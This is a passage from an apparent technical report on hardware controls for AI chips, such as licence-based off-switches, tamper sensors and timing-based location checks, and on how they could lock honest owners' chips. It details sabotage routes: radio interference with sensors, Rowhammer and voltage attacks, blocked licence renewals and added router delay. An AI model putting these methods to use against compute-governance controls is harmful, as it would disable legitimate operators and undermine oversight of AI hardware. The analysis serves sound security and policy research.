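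Those percentages are illustrative, and real sensors are not independent, because one disturbance can affect several. But if any single sensor can trigger the response, as Petrie and Aarne propose, adding a sensor never makes the saboteur's task harder.

The table below sorts the ways of inducing a lockdown by the access they need, starting with the most.

| Access | What the adversary could disturb | Evidence | Likely reach |
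|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the device | Almost any sensor | HSM makers' warnings about accidental damage | One enclosure at a time |
| Control of the building's cooling or power | Temperature, supply voltage, weak batteries | Mostly inference from designs | A room or a building |
| Presence nearby | Sensor readings, by radio interference | Experiments on thermometers and medical equipment | Devices within a few metres |
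| Ability to run software | Memory checks, power, heat | Experiments on processors, programmable chips and GPUs | Every machine that runs the program |

Software needs the least access and could reach the most chips. It is also the route that researchers have tested most on computing hardware.

### Hands on the device

Someone who can handle an enclosure can set off its tamper sensors by damaging its mesh or chilling it. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* (Halak, Hall and colleagues, 2022) presents a tamper-detection system for military and infrastructure devices. It lists sabotage as one of an attacker's three likely aims, along with stealing data and causing malfunctions. It concludes that designers cannot completely remove the risk of sabotage, because anyone who can reach the device can destroy it or shut it down.

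A tamper response still makes matters worse by turning slight damage into a total loss. Halak and colleagues argue that accidental damage does more harm to a PUF-based enclosure than to a battery-backed one, because without its key the device cannot authenticate its firmware and stops working altogether. One small hole in a rack-sized enclosure might disable every GPU inside, whereas a saboteur would otherwise have to damage them one by one.

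Their prototype uses machine learning to distinguish two normal environments from four kinds of physical attack, partly to filter out false alarms. This should help with accidents, but it would help much less against a saboteur who drills into the enclosure, because the system would correctly classify the drilling as an attack.

### Control of the building's cooling or power

An adversary who controlled a data centre's cooling or power, perhaps by hacking the building's management system, could affect every enclosure inside. How the enclosures would respond has to be inferred from their designs.

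Overheating is probably a poor way to set off the tamper sensors in a well-designed enclosure, because the ordinary thermal cutoff should switch the chip off first. Cold is harder to guard against because switching a chip off makes it colder. If a designer chose a low-temperature limit near freezing, like the one IBM sets for stored cards, an idle machine in a hall cooled with winter air might reach it.

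A healthy tamper circuit would keep running on battery power if the mains were cut, so it would not trip immediately. In an ageing fleet, though, a power cut would trip every circuit with a weak battery at once, the kind of shared failure that ICANN feared.

### Radio interference from nearby

*Trick or Heat?* (Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that radio waves can change a temperature sensor's reading without changing the temperature. Many temperature sensors produce a tiny voltage, which an amplifier enlarges before the device converts it to a number. The sensor's wires act as an antenna, so a radio wave adds a rapidly alternating voltage. This added voltage should average out to zero, but the amplifier's transistors do not respond in exact proportion to their input, so the average shifts and changes the reading.

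Part of the amplifier's response depends on the square of the incoming voltage. For a wave A cos ωt, the square is A²/2 plus a component that alternates at twice the original frequency. Filtering can remove the alternating component, but the constant A²/2 remains and looks like a change in temperature. This offset can raise or lower the reading, depending on the circuit and the frequency. It is roughly proportional to the power of the radio signal and, in open air, shrinks with the square of the distance from the transmitter.

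Tu and colleagues tested ten real systems, including an infant incubator, laboratory equipment and a 3D printer, and changed the temperature readings of all ten. They could raise the incubator's reading by 58 °C or lower it by 16 °C from 10 cm away, and raise it by 8.5 °C or lower it by 4.3 °C from a metre away. The interference also worked through a wall. The greatest distance at which they could shift a reading by half a degree ranged from 25 cm for the printer to an estimated 16 metres for a commercial temperature controller.

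The researchers wanted to overheat or chill the incubator without anyone noticing, so they had to keep the false skin-temperature reading within 1 °C of the chosen setting. A larger difference would have set off the alarm. An attacker who only wanted to trigger it would not have had this limit.

These results are only weak evidence about accelerators. Sensors inside a closed metal enclosure should pick up less interference than the external probes on many of the systems tested, as should sensors built into a chip, because their wires are very short. But shielding is not always enough. One laboratory oven had metal panels and foil around most of its internal sensor wire, yet radio waves from 10 cm away still raised its temperature reading by 42 °C, apparently by entering through small gaps. An accelerator's enclosure would also need openings for power, data and coolant.

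Sensors that use reflected radio waves to detect intruders might be easier to set off on purpose, because they have to respond to radio waves to work.

### Memory errors that lock a processor

*SGX-Bomb* (2017) is the clearest demonstration of an induced lockdown on a computer. Jang, Lee and colleagues used an ordinary program to trigger a defence that Intel had designed against physical attacks.

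Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program keep its data in a protected region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. The processor encrypts this data before sending it to the memory chips and uses a tree of check values to detect any change. The top of the tree stays inside the processor, beyond an attacker's reach. If the data comes back altered, the processor locks its memory controller and stops. Intel's designers assumed that only someone with physical access could alter the data, so a complete halt seemed reasonable.

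A weakness called Rowhammer undermined that assumption. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges in rows of cells. When a program repeatedly accesses some rows, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until a bit changes. Software can therefore alter memory it never writes to, and the processor cannot distinguish this from physical tampering.

Jang and colleagues ran their program on a desktop processor with 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The fastest lock took 283 seconds at the memory's default settings, and one second when they made the memory more vulnerable by refreshing its charges less often. They gave no typical figure because the timing varied too much. The locked machine did not respond to the keyboard or the network, and the reset button worked only by making the motherboard turn the power off and on again.

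The program needed no administrator privileges. It was also simpler than other Rowhammer attacks because changing any bit in a protected region of up to 128 megabytes would lock the processor. An attacker who wants control of the machine has to change particular bits, such as those that control who may write to a piece of memory. *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* separately reported the same system-wide halt, and the 2017 paper warned that attackers could use it in coordinated attacks to take down entire clouds.

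Intel told Jang and colleagues that vulnerable memory was the cause, and the researchers agreed that SGX itself was not at fault. But they questioned the severity of the processor's response and suggested that it could disable only SGX and leave other programs running. If a governed accelerator treated every failed memory check as tampering, software could lock it by causing a memory fault.

### Memory errors on GPUs

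Rowhammer attacks on GPUs have improved quickly. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight changed bits across four banks, or sections, of memory on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card. *GPUThor* (2026), by Lin, Qu and colleagues, reported more than 57,000 across four banks on the same model, with error correction switched off.

Nvidia's recommended defence is error-correcting memory, which repairs single wrong bits. It can detect two wrong bits in the same small block of data but cannot repair them, so the GPU stops. With this protection on, Lin and colleagues caused about one stop an hour on the A6000, and estimated that the more vulnerable A5000 would stop every 20 minutes. Each time, the GPU ended all running programs and stayed unusable until a reset. Using a published average repair time of 0.3 hours for cloud GPUs, they calculated that an attack on the A6000 would make it unusable for about 5.5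 hours a day.

The damage can also outlast a reset. After each uncorrectable error, the GPU replaces the affected row of memory with a spare, but each bank has only eight. On the A6000, the ninth error in one bank came within 18 hours and set a flag that qualifies the card for replacement as defective. Lin and colleagues worried that dishonest owners would use this to claim free replacements. A hostile customer renting someone else's card could presumably set the flag too.

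This is the closest GPU parallel to an induced lockdown, since an ordinary program triggers the chip's own protection, which then stops the chip. However, the attack did not change any bits on the newer GPUs that Lin and colleagues tested, or on those with high-bandwidth memory. Large AI accelerators use this type of memory. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also usually confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which avoids a full reset.

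Current AI accelerators therefore look much harder to stop this way, though newer attack methods could change that. According to *GPUBreach* (2026), Nvidia suggests in a security notice that Rowhammer may affect several GPU generations, including Hopper and Blackwell.

### Voltage drops and heat from software

Software can also disturb a chip's power supply. When many circuits switch at once, they draw a surge of current and the voltage drops. Researchers have mainly studied this on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose internal circuits the user can rearrange. Cloud companies rent out FPGAs, so a customer can load a circuit designed only to waste power.

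In *Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures*, La, Pham and colleagues (2021) deliberately crashed machines on Amazon's cloud, using designs that had passed Amazon's advance checks. Amazon also had three protections while designs ran: a warning at high power, an automatic halt to the customer's clock signals, and a shutdown if the chip became too hot. In one test, the researchers suspected that the overheating shutdown had cut the chip off, which would count as a lockdown in the sense used here, but they did not confirm it.

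In 96 further trials, they waited an average of about an hour, and at most 22 hours, to start a new machine after a crash. Their abstract, however, gives outages of about one hour to over 200 hours. Dirk's *How to render cloud FPGAs useless*, a later talk on such attacks, put the typical outage at several hours. La and colleagues estimated that the lost rental income was about ten times what the attacker would pay.

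Limiting each customer of a shared FPGA to a small part of the chip does not solve the problem. In *DoS-FPGA*, Nassar, Machauer and colleagues (2024) gave each malicious customer at most 15% of the chip, about half of what such an attack usually needs. The malicious circuits coordinated by sensing the tiny voltage changes that each one caused. Coordinated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with 30% for uncoordinated ones. However, few commercial clouds share FPGAs this way. In *Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments*, Gerber (2025) used similar voltage drops to crash a board running an AI model, and someone had to turn the power off and on to recover it.

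These experiments apply only partly to GPUs, because customers cannot rewire them. Customers can still control when a GPU is busy or idle. Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) found in *Bit2Watt* that ordinary user programs could make a GPU's power draw rise and fall thousands of times a second, and that an attacker could hide a similar pattern in the training of a language model.

Ji and colleagues then modelled 1,000 GPUs doing this in unison on a one-megawatt local power system that got 90% of its supply from sources such as solar panels. Current distortion, which measures how far the current departs from a smooth wave, reached 46.8%, and the system became unstable. Disturbances like these could trip a data centre's protective equipment. The researchers tested real GPUs and solar inverters, but they used a worst-case simulation to estimate the effects on a whole facility.

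None of these studies measured whether such swings would set off a tamper sensor. The power supplies and regulators between the grid and the chip would smooth out many outside disturbances. The chip's own surges are a more direct threat because they occur on the same side of the regulator as the sensor. If the sensor's threshold were only just above the swings of normal training, a program that deliberately exaggerated those swings might trip it.

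Heating a chip through software seems less promising for a saboteur. Semiconductor Engineering's *Temperature* describes early research that forced a computer to reset by heating it, and *Reduced Cooling Redundancy* reported that hostile workloads could quickly raise a server's temperature in data centres with little spare cooling. On a modern chip, though, the thermal cutoff should again act before any tamper sensor. Intel's *Software-based Thermal Glitching* treats it as an open question whether programs alone can heat a chip in a way that causes targeted, repeatable errors. A saboteur might not need errors of that kind, since one badly timed error could make a check fail.

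### Commands that start a tamper response

On some chips, software or customer-designed circuits can start a tamper response without disturbing a sensor. Intel and Microchip both offer this as a documented feature on FPGAs. Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) describes monitors for clock frequency, voltage and temperature, and a connection that lets the user's own circuits start a tamper response. Microchip's *Tamper Response* explains that an owner might want this feature because the product containing the chip may have its own tamper detectors, which need a way to trigger the chip's response.

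This feature makes sense when the person who loads the circuits also owns the chip. On a rented accelerator, anyone who gained control of a similar connection could lock the chip on command. Petrie and colleagues' plan to separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor would prevent this, unless a maintenance or testing feature reconnected them.

### Glitch detectors that cancel permission to run

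A glitch detector could also stop a chip without erasing anything. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential operation and holds a usage allowance. A valid licence increases the allowance, each authorised operation reduces it by one, and the block halts its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

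Petrie suggests that each block could include a detector for voltage or laser glitches that resets the allowance when it detects an attack. Setting off this detector would stop an honest owner's chip as if its licence had run out. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so interrupting the power would have the same effect even without a detector.

The large number of blocks is meant to frustrate thieves. Petrie notes that defenders in computer security usually have to win every time, while an attacker has to win only once. He argues that his design reverses this, because an attacker who wanted to use an unlicensed chip would have to get around thousands of blocks without damaging it. A saboteur, however, still has to win only once. Petrie observes that a fault in any local part of an AI chip would make the overall computation faulty, so stopping one block might be enough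 to spoil the chip's work.

If a chip has 10,000 such detectors and a disturbance has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of tripping each, the chance that at least one trips is 63%. Even at one in a million each, the chance is about 1%, which would mean roughly 100 stopped chips in a cluster of 10,000. Real disturbances would probably trip many neighbouring detectors together, so fewer chips might stop, but each stopped chip would lose more of its blocks.

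One of Petrie's listed security goals is to prevent anyone from exploiting the blocks to stop legitimate use. His threat table covers some ways of doing so, including destroying the signing keys and cutting the network, but not setting off the glitch detectors on purpose.

The consequences would be milder than those of zeroization, because the chip's circuits and data remain intact and a block that has lost its allowance can request a new licence, just as it does after a restart. But each block needs its own licence, because each generates its own random number for the authoriser to sign. If one power disturbance reset 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, the authoriser would have to issue 10 million licences before the whole cluster could work again.

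## Lockdown when permission to run stops arriving

A chip whose sensors all work perfectly can still lock because an expected message did not arrive. Licensing schemes depend on this because a regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to smuggled chips, which may be in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. Petrie therefore built his embedded off-switch as a dead-man's switch, like the pedal that stops a train when the driver lets go. The chip runs only while it keeps receiving licences, so the authoriser, the party that signs them, can stop it by issuing no more.

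The weakness is that a cut cable looks the same to the chip as a refusal.

### How the embedded off-switch works

Each of the thousands of security blocks in Petrie's design repeats the same cycle:

1. The block generates a random number 128 bits long. The chip sends it to the authoriser, probably through the owner's computers.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
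3. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. The block subtracts one for each operation it performs, and stops at zero.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Because the allowance counts operations instead of hours, the block needs no clock, so licences can't expire because the time is wrong. Counting operations also means a busy chip uses up its allowance faster than an idle one. In an outage, an operator could presumably make the allowance last about twice as long by halving the workload.

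Petrie's design includes many copies of the blocks but does not duplicate the parts that serve them. He suggests that a small processor on the chip could collect the blocks' random numbers and deliver their licences. He argues that this processor's security matters less because the blocks do not rely on anything outside themselves for security, so a hacked processor could not forge a licence. But it could still fail to deliver one, and a single bug in it might prevent every block on the chip from receiving licences.

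Petrie sketches a version for people who distrust random number generators, in which each block keeps a permanent count of the licences it has used by burning one antifuse per licence. He calculates that 2,000 antifuses would be enough for daily licences over five years. A block that used two licences a day would run out in less than three years, and nobody could replace the burned antifuses. Each power-on requires a new licence, so frequent crashes or a saboteur who kept cutting the power would make the block run out sooner.

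*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists this kind of on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still require research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. The failures described below are therefore inferred from the design.

### Storing licences in advance

An earlier design by Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, would add licence checks to the firmware of existing chips, without new hardware. Petrie thought Nvidia's H100 probably had the necessary security features. Each licence would cover one specific chip for a set number of clock cycles. In his example, a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles would last about six and a half days on a chip running at 1.8 billion cycles a second.

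Each of these licences has a serial number, and the chip accepts only numbers higher than any it has already used, so the authoriser can sign a licence without first getting a random number from the chip. The owner can therefore load several licences in advance, and the chip starts the next when one runs out. An owner whose chips are disconnected from the internet could apply for licences by email.

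In both designs, switching the chip off loses whatever remains of the current licence. In the firmware version, the chip can then start a stored spare licence without contacting anyone. In the embedded version, it has to send out new random numbers and wait for replies, so it cannot store spares.

The firmware version can also lock falsely. Petrie suggests comparing several usage meters to detect tampering, and throwing away the remaining allowance if they disagree. An honest owner with a faulty meter would then lose the rest of the licence. The chip may also have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences over its lifetime. Larger licences would make that space last longer, but each restart would waste more of the allowance.

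### How renewals fail without an attack

A broken network connection is the most obvious cause. In June 2026, a fibre cut near Saint Lucia took one of the island's largest internet providers offline for about 20 hours, according to Cloudflare traffic data reported in *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026).

The authoriser's own systems can also fail. Cloudflare (2025) traced a November 2025 outage that affected many of its services to a bug in the software that generated a file for detecting bots. Physical damage can take much longer to repair. Ohlsen reports that drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in early March 2026, and that at the end of April Amazon still could not reliably run customers' applications in that region. An authoriser that depended on those buildings would have been out of action for around two months.

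An authoriser can also be online but issue licences that no chip will accept. On 5 May 2026, DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de internet addresses, replaced a signing key and began producing invalid signatures. Software around the world that checks these signatures treated every .de site as if someone had tampered with it and refused to connect. Failed lookups also triggered retries, which increased the number of queries during the outage. Locked chips that kept requesting licences could put the same extra load on an authoriser that was already having problems.

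That load could already be heavy. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks that need two licences a day, which comes to about 23,000 signatures a second. If all those chips lost their allowances at once, an authoriser working at that rate would need half a day to sign one new licence for every block.

### Lost keys and missing signatures

Losing the signing keys would be worse than any outage, because Petrie warns that the chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every copy. He recommends keeping the keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), with strict physical security and encrypted backups in several countries or regions. HSMs can erase their own keys after a false alarm, so the backups matter even if nobody attacks.

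The embedded design makes recovery especially difficult because the public key is part of the circuit. Petrie chose this to prevent anyone from loading the wrong key after manufacture, but it also means the authoriser can never replace a lost private key. In the 2024 design, the public key is in the firmware, so the manufacturer could presumably release an update with a new one.

Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign each licence, to make key theft harder. This adds another way for renewals to fail. Suppose there are three signers and each is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others. If all three must sign, licences are unavailable about 3% of the time, or 11 days a year. If any two are enough, this falls to 0.03%, or less than three hours a year, but a thief needs to steal only two keys instead of three.

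Political disagreements could last much longer than technical faults. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers an agreement in which a group of major states must all sign each update to the rules. Each update would expire after perhaps one to three months. If the states could not agree on the next update, every chip under the agreement would lock down, including those whose owners had followed every rule. This would be a false lockdown in the sense used here, because nobody had decided to stop the chips.

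Their solution is to let a smaller number of signers extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough, no single state could hold up the system, but a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, although with three signers any two could still block an extension. Aarne and Petrie also discuss letting an expired chip fall back to a restrictive set of basic permissions, but they think this would be technically very difficult in early versions.

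Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states license an individual chip to operate, so that the chip would stop only if all of them refused.

### Longer licences and other delivery routes

In case the network fails, Petrie proposes licences that last long enough, perhaps days, for people to restore communication, and emergency routes such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. Petrie and Aarne also note that licences can be sent by any channel.

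The data is small enough to make this realistic. Petrie estimates that the random numbers come to about 10 kilobytes, apparently per chip. For 10,000 chips that is 100 megabytes, which would fit on a memory stick or take about 13 minutes to send over a one-megabit-per-second satellite link. A site could therefore lose nearly all its internet connection and still renew its licences, if someone had set up and tested the backup route beforehand.

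However, a courier has to make a round trip, taking the random numbers to the authoriser and bringing the licences back. If the chips lose power in the meantime, they will presumably generate new numbers when they restart, and the licences already on the way will be useless. Some operators of isolated data centres may also object to sending out 10 kilobytes of random-looking data from each chip, because it could hide stolen secrets. Petrie acknowledges this concern.

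Another option is to make expiry less severe. For example, a chip could drop to 1% of its performance when its licence expired, instead of stopping completely. That might be enough to run diagnostics and request a new licence, but the owner would still lose nearly all of the chip's value.

### Restarting during an outage

Licences that last for days protect a chip from an authoriser outage only while the chip stays on. Every block's allowance starts at zero at power-on, so a chip that loses power during the outage locks as soon as it restarts, even if it had 29 days left on a 30-day licence. It stays locked until the authoriser can issue licences again.

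Petrie does not discuss this consequence, and it weakens his main remedy. Technicians routinely turn machines off to replace parts or clear faults. During an outage they would have to leave them on, and an operator who restarted everything to fix a network problem would lock the whole site.

Power and network failures tend to happen together. When Super Typhoon Sinlaku passed Guam in April 2026, it cut power across the island, and internet traffic fell by up to 80%. Cloudflare's *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026) lists power failures among the causes of internet disruptions in the following quarter. A data centre with good backup power would keep running through many of these events, but if its generators failed, the chips would restart just when they could not get new licences.

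### Working out how often a site would lock

If the chips never restart during an outage, the number of lockdowns a year at a site is:

lockdowns per year = λ × P(D > R)

Here λ is the number of outages a year, D is the length of an outage, and R is how long the remaining allowance lasts at the current workload. P(D > R) is the chance that an outage lasts longer than the allowance.

R depends on when the chip renews. If it renews often, R is close to the full grace period G, the time a chip keeps working after renewals stop. If it waits until its allowance has nearly run out, an outage could begin at any point in the licence, and an outage of length D, shorter than G, has a D/G chance of locking the chip. With three-day licences, a 20-hour outage would lock such a chip 28% of the time but would not lock a chip that renewed every hour.

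A chip also locks if it restarts during an outage. If it loses power at random, once every m days on average, its chance of restarting at least once during an outage of D days is 1 − e^(−D/m). An outage longer than G always locks the chip, and a shorter one locks it with that probability.

Real outages vary widely in length. Undersea cables carry about 99% of transoceanic data, according to Island Security Policy Institute's *Pacific Undersea Cables Explained* (2026), and islands often have few cables. A volcanic eruption cut Tonga's international cable on 15 January 2022, and the repair took until 22 February. Phone and data services on Cuba's Isle of Youth were almost completely down for nearly a week in September 2026 (Martinez, *ETECSA Reports "Gradual Restoration of Voice and Data Services"*, 2026). Governments also cause outages. Cloudflare measured a shutdown of about 26 hours during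 Tanzania's 2025 election, and Ohlsen describes an 88-day shutdown in Iran and much shorter ones that Iraq and Sudan imposed to stop cheating in exams.

The table below shows how each outage would have affected a chip that started the outage with a full allowance, could not use another route and did not restart.

| Outage | Approximate length | 1-hour grace period | 3-day grace period | 30-day grace period |
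|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, exam shutdown, 2026 | 1.5 hours | Locks | Runs | Runs |
| Sudan, exam shutdown, 2026 | 3.5 hours | Locks | Runs | Runs |
| Tanzania, power failure, 2026 | 5 hours or more | Locks | Runs | Runs |
| Saint Lucia, fibre cut, 2026 | 20 hours | Locks | Runs | Runs |
| Tanzania, election shutdown, 2025 | 26 hours | Locks | Runs | Runs |
| Isle of Youth, service failure, 2026 | Nearly a week | Locks | Locks | Runs |
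| Tonga, eruption, 2022 | 38 days | Locks | Locks | Locks |
| Iran, government shutdown, 2026 | 88 days | Locks | Locks | Locks |

The next table gives the expected number of lockdowns per chip over ten years if a site has one outage a year and each of these eight lengths is equally likely. It counts the Isle of Youth outage as 6.5 days and the Tanzanian power failure as 5 hours.

| Grace period | No restarts | A restart every 30 days on average | A restart every 7 days on average |
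|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 days | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 30 days | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Lengthening the grace period from one hour to three days prevents most of the lockdowns. Extending it from three days to thirty prevents far fewer, and over half of that second gain disappears if chips restart every week. At a site with 10,000 chips that each restart about once a month, a week-long outage like the Isle of Youth's would stop roughly 1,950 of them despite a 30-day grace period. A large training run spread over the whole site might stop much sooner.

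These figures illustrate the formula and are not a forecast. The eight outages are notable ones from different places, some were only partial, and a large data centre would normally have several independent links. The result also depends heavily on the sample. Ohlsen counted ten exam shutdowns in Sudan and three in Iraq, and treating each as a separate outage lowers the chance that an outage outlasts a three-day grace period from 38% to 16%. Even Tonga regained some satellite service well before its cable was repaired, and that service might have been enough to carry licences.

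### What a long grace period costs

A diverted chip also keeps running until the grace period ends. A thousand diverted chips would provide 1,000 chip-hours of computing with a one-hour grace period, 72,000 with three days and 720,000 with thirty. A regulator who wanted to stop every chip in an emergency might have to wait up to a month, or longer if owners made their allowances last by running fewer jobs.

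With the embedded off-switch, the security risk of a long licence depends heavily on how the chip is diverted. Smugglers normally have to unplug a chip to move it, which resets its allowance to zero, so a long licence would help them very little unless they kept the chip powered on the journey. It would help those who can keep the chips running where they are, such as an owner who breaks an agreement or soldiers who seize a data centre intact.

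So the rule that locks honest owners' chips after a power cut is also a strong protection against smuggling. The firmware design gives up some of that protection, because the stored licences that let an honest owner restart during an outage also stay on a chip that is stolen. Petrie suggests that regulators could limit stockpiling by asking for proof that a chip had used its earlier licences before they issued more. The chip would still need to hold a small reserve for outages.

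### Blocking renewals on purpose

Someone can trigger a lockdown this way just by keeping licences from arriving until the allowance runs out, without touching the chip or breaking any cryptography.

One way to stop permission from arriving is to cut the links that carry it. Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reports that damage to an undersea cable between Tartous and Alexandria, Egypt, severely disrupted Syria's internet service, and that the state telecom operator blamed sabotage. A government can block its own country's connections more thoroughly and for longer, as Iran did. Permission could still arrive by satellite or courier after most cable cuts, but a government could also jam the satellite signal or stop the courier at the border.

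An adversary could instead flood the authoriser with traffic so that genuine requests could not get through. Cloudflare (2026) reported stopping more than 8,200 such attacks an hour across its network in the third quarter of 2026, as attackers moved towards shorter and more frequent attacks. A flood lasting a few minutes would not matter to a chip with three days of allowance, but it could seriously disrupt chips whose licences lasted only minutes. An authoriser serving many sites would also be a more attractive target than any single data centre, since a long enough flood would lock every site.

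Using malware on the owner's computers might be even easier. Requests and licences probably pass through those machines, and a program that quietly discarded them would have the same effect as a cut cable. The operator might notice only when the allowance ran low, unless the chips gave early warning that renewals had stopped.

The reset at power-on also allows a much faster attack. An adversary who could interrupt a site's power would only need to block renewals around the time of the restart. The chips would lock at once, whatever the length of their licences, and stay locked for as long as the blocking continued. A long grace period offers little protection because neither the power cut nor the blocking has to last for days.

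### Delaying location checks

Some proposals would make permission to run depend on where the chip is. Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock that would shut a chip down if it could not prove it was close enough to an approved server. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, considered timing the most promising way to check a chip's location. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so each kilometre adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip. A chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres.

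With this method, a smuggler cannot make a distant chip look close, because no signal can travel faster than light. But anyone on the route can delay the signal, so a saboteur can easily make a nearby chip look distant.

Timing checks are also the location checks most likely to come into use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that a basic version already works on H100s and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own. In Tavenner's interview, the researcher Jacob Feldgoise said that only timing checks and physical inspections met his team's criteria for security and accuracy, and that timing checks were more cost-effective. Neither Nvidia's work nor the Chip Security Act requires a chip to lock when it fails a check.

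*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts a 5G radio inside the accelerator's package to answer timed challenges through a private mobile cell at the data centre. An earlier scheme, PowerCATS, erased the chip's key after a failed check. *5G CATS* uses simulated round-trip times to test how a permanent lock like this would affect honest chips. With the time limit set so that 99.9% of honest replies would pass, 11 of the 20 honest chips had locked permanently within 1,000 checks.

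Simple probability predicts about the same result. If each check has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 checks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With hourly checks, most of a fleet would be disabled in six weeks without any attack.

Their solution gives the chip a short lease each time it passes a check. If it fails, it stops when the lease runs out and resumes at the next successful check, with its keys intact. In a replay of the same data, no honest chip stopped for more than one round. To catch a relay that passes only some of the time, the verifier also flags any chip that fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If failures by honest chips are independent, a false flag should occur about once in a million windows of 1,000 checks.

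Congestion or a faulty router would cause failures to occur in clusters, so the true rate of false flags could be much higher. Rajaraman and colleagues saw no clustering, but they simulated a cell with only one device and no other traffic. In a real data centre, hundreds or thousands of chips might share a cell.

Their tests of smuggled chips also indicate how little delay a saboteur would need. They simulated a chip in a forbidden region that sent its replies to the approved cell over a long fibre. What the verifier sees in that case is extra delay, and an honest chip whose signals someone had slowed down would look the same. The results can therefore be read in terms of sabotage:

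| Added round-trip delay | Equivalent fibre length | Effect on the simulated chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 milliseconds | 50 km | About 1% of checks fail; 14 of 20 chips flagged within 1,000 checks |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | All 20 flagged, typically after 374 checks |
| 2.5 milliseconds | 250 km | 99% of checks fail |
| 3 milliseconds | 300 km | Every check fails; all 20 flagged within nine checks |

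Anyone who controlled a router between the cell and the verifier could add three milliseconds to every message. With one check a minute, even a one-millisecond delay would typically get an honest chip flagged in about six hours, and the operator might never notice the delay. Rajaraman and colleagues leave policymakers to decide what happens to a flagged chip. Jamming the radio would stop the chip, because it runs only while challenges keep arriving.

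A looser time limit would make sabotage harder but smuggling easier. On an ordinary 5G network, where honest reply times vary far more, the simulated verifier rejected only 0.4% of checks when the signal took a 1,000-kilometre detour. A saboteur would have to add more than 10 milliseconds of delay to have much effect, but a smuggler could hide a chip 1,000 kilometres away.

Checks over the ordinary internet could fail by accident in the same way. If a cable broke and traffic took a route 3,000 kilometres longer, the round trip to a chip that had not moved would take about 30 milliseconds longer. A verifier can ignore brief congestion by repeating the check and keeping only the fastest reply, since delays never make a chip look closer than it is. That does not help if every reply is late because the route is longer or someone is holding the messages back. The owner would then need another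 way to prove where the chip was, such as a physical inspection, and a grace period long enough for an inspector to get there.

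## Lockdown when the clock is wrong

Petrie's embedded off-switch needs no clock, but many rules proposed for AI chips depend on dates. A compulsory update might be due every three months, states might have to renew an agreement by a certain day, and the certificates that machines use to recognise one another normally have start and expiry dates. Petrie and Aarne therefore list accurate timekeeping among their design goals for flexHEG, and want the guarantee processor to have a reliable real-time clock. If that clock is wrong, a chip can lock even though its permission is valid and its network is working.

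Suppose a licence is valid from a start time S to an expiry time E. If the true time is t and the clock is wrong by ε, the chip checks whether S ≤ t + ε ≤ E. It will therefore reject a valid licence as expired if the clock is fast by more than the time remaining, E − t, or as not yet valid if the clock is slow by more than the time since the start, t − S. For example, a chip whose clock is one minute slow would reject a new licence for the first minute after signing if the licence started at the moment it was signed. The authoriser could avoid this by dating each licence from the day before.

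A cheating owner would usually want to turn the clock back to keep using an expired licence, while a saboteur would usually want to push it forward. A governed chip therefore needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back, but this also makes a forward jump hard to repair. If the clock jumped to 2040, a correction to 2026 would look just like an attempt to cheat.

### Drift in the chip's own clock

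The simplest clock is an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal that vibrates at a nearly constant rate, with a circuit that counts the vibrations. A battery keeps it running when the power is off. The example below assumes an error of 20 parts per million (ppm) for an ordinary crystal and 100 ppm for a poor one, since temperature and age can both change the rate.

A clock whose crystal is off by 20 ppm gains or loses about 631 seconds a year, or roughly ten minutes. If a chip received a three-day licence after a year in storage, the licence would end about ten minutes early if the clock had run fast, or appear not to have started for the first ten minutes if it had run slow.

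| Source of error | Size of error | Compared with a three-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ppm drift over three days | 5 seconds | 0.002% |
| 20 ppm drift over a year | 10.5 minutes | 0.24% |
| 100 ppm drift over a year | 53 minutes | 1.2% |
| A 12-year jump | 4,383 days | 1,461 times as long |

At 20 ppm, the clock would take about 400 years to drift by three days. Drift matters more if a rule needs precise time. Pen Test Partners' *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety* (2025) reports that a text link between pilots and air traffic controllers fails if their clocks differ by more than a second. A clock drifting at 20 ppm would reach that limit in about 14 hours.

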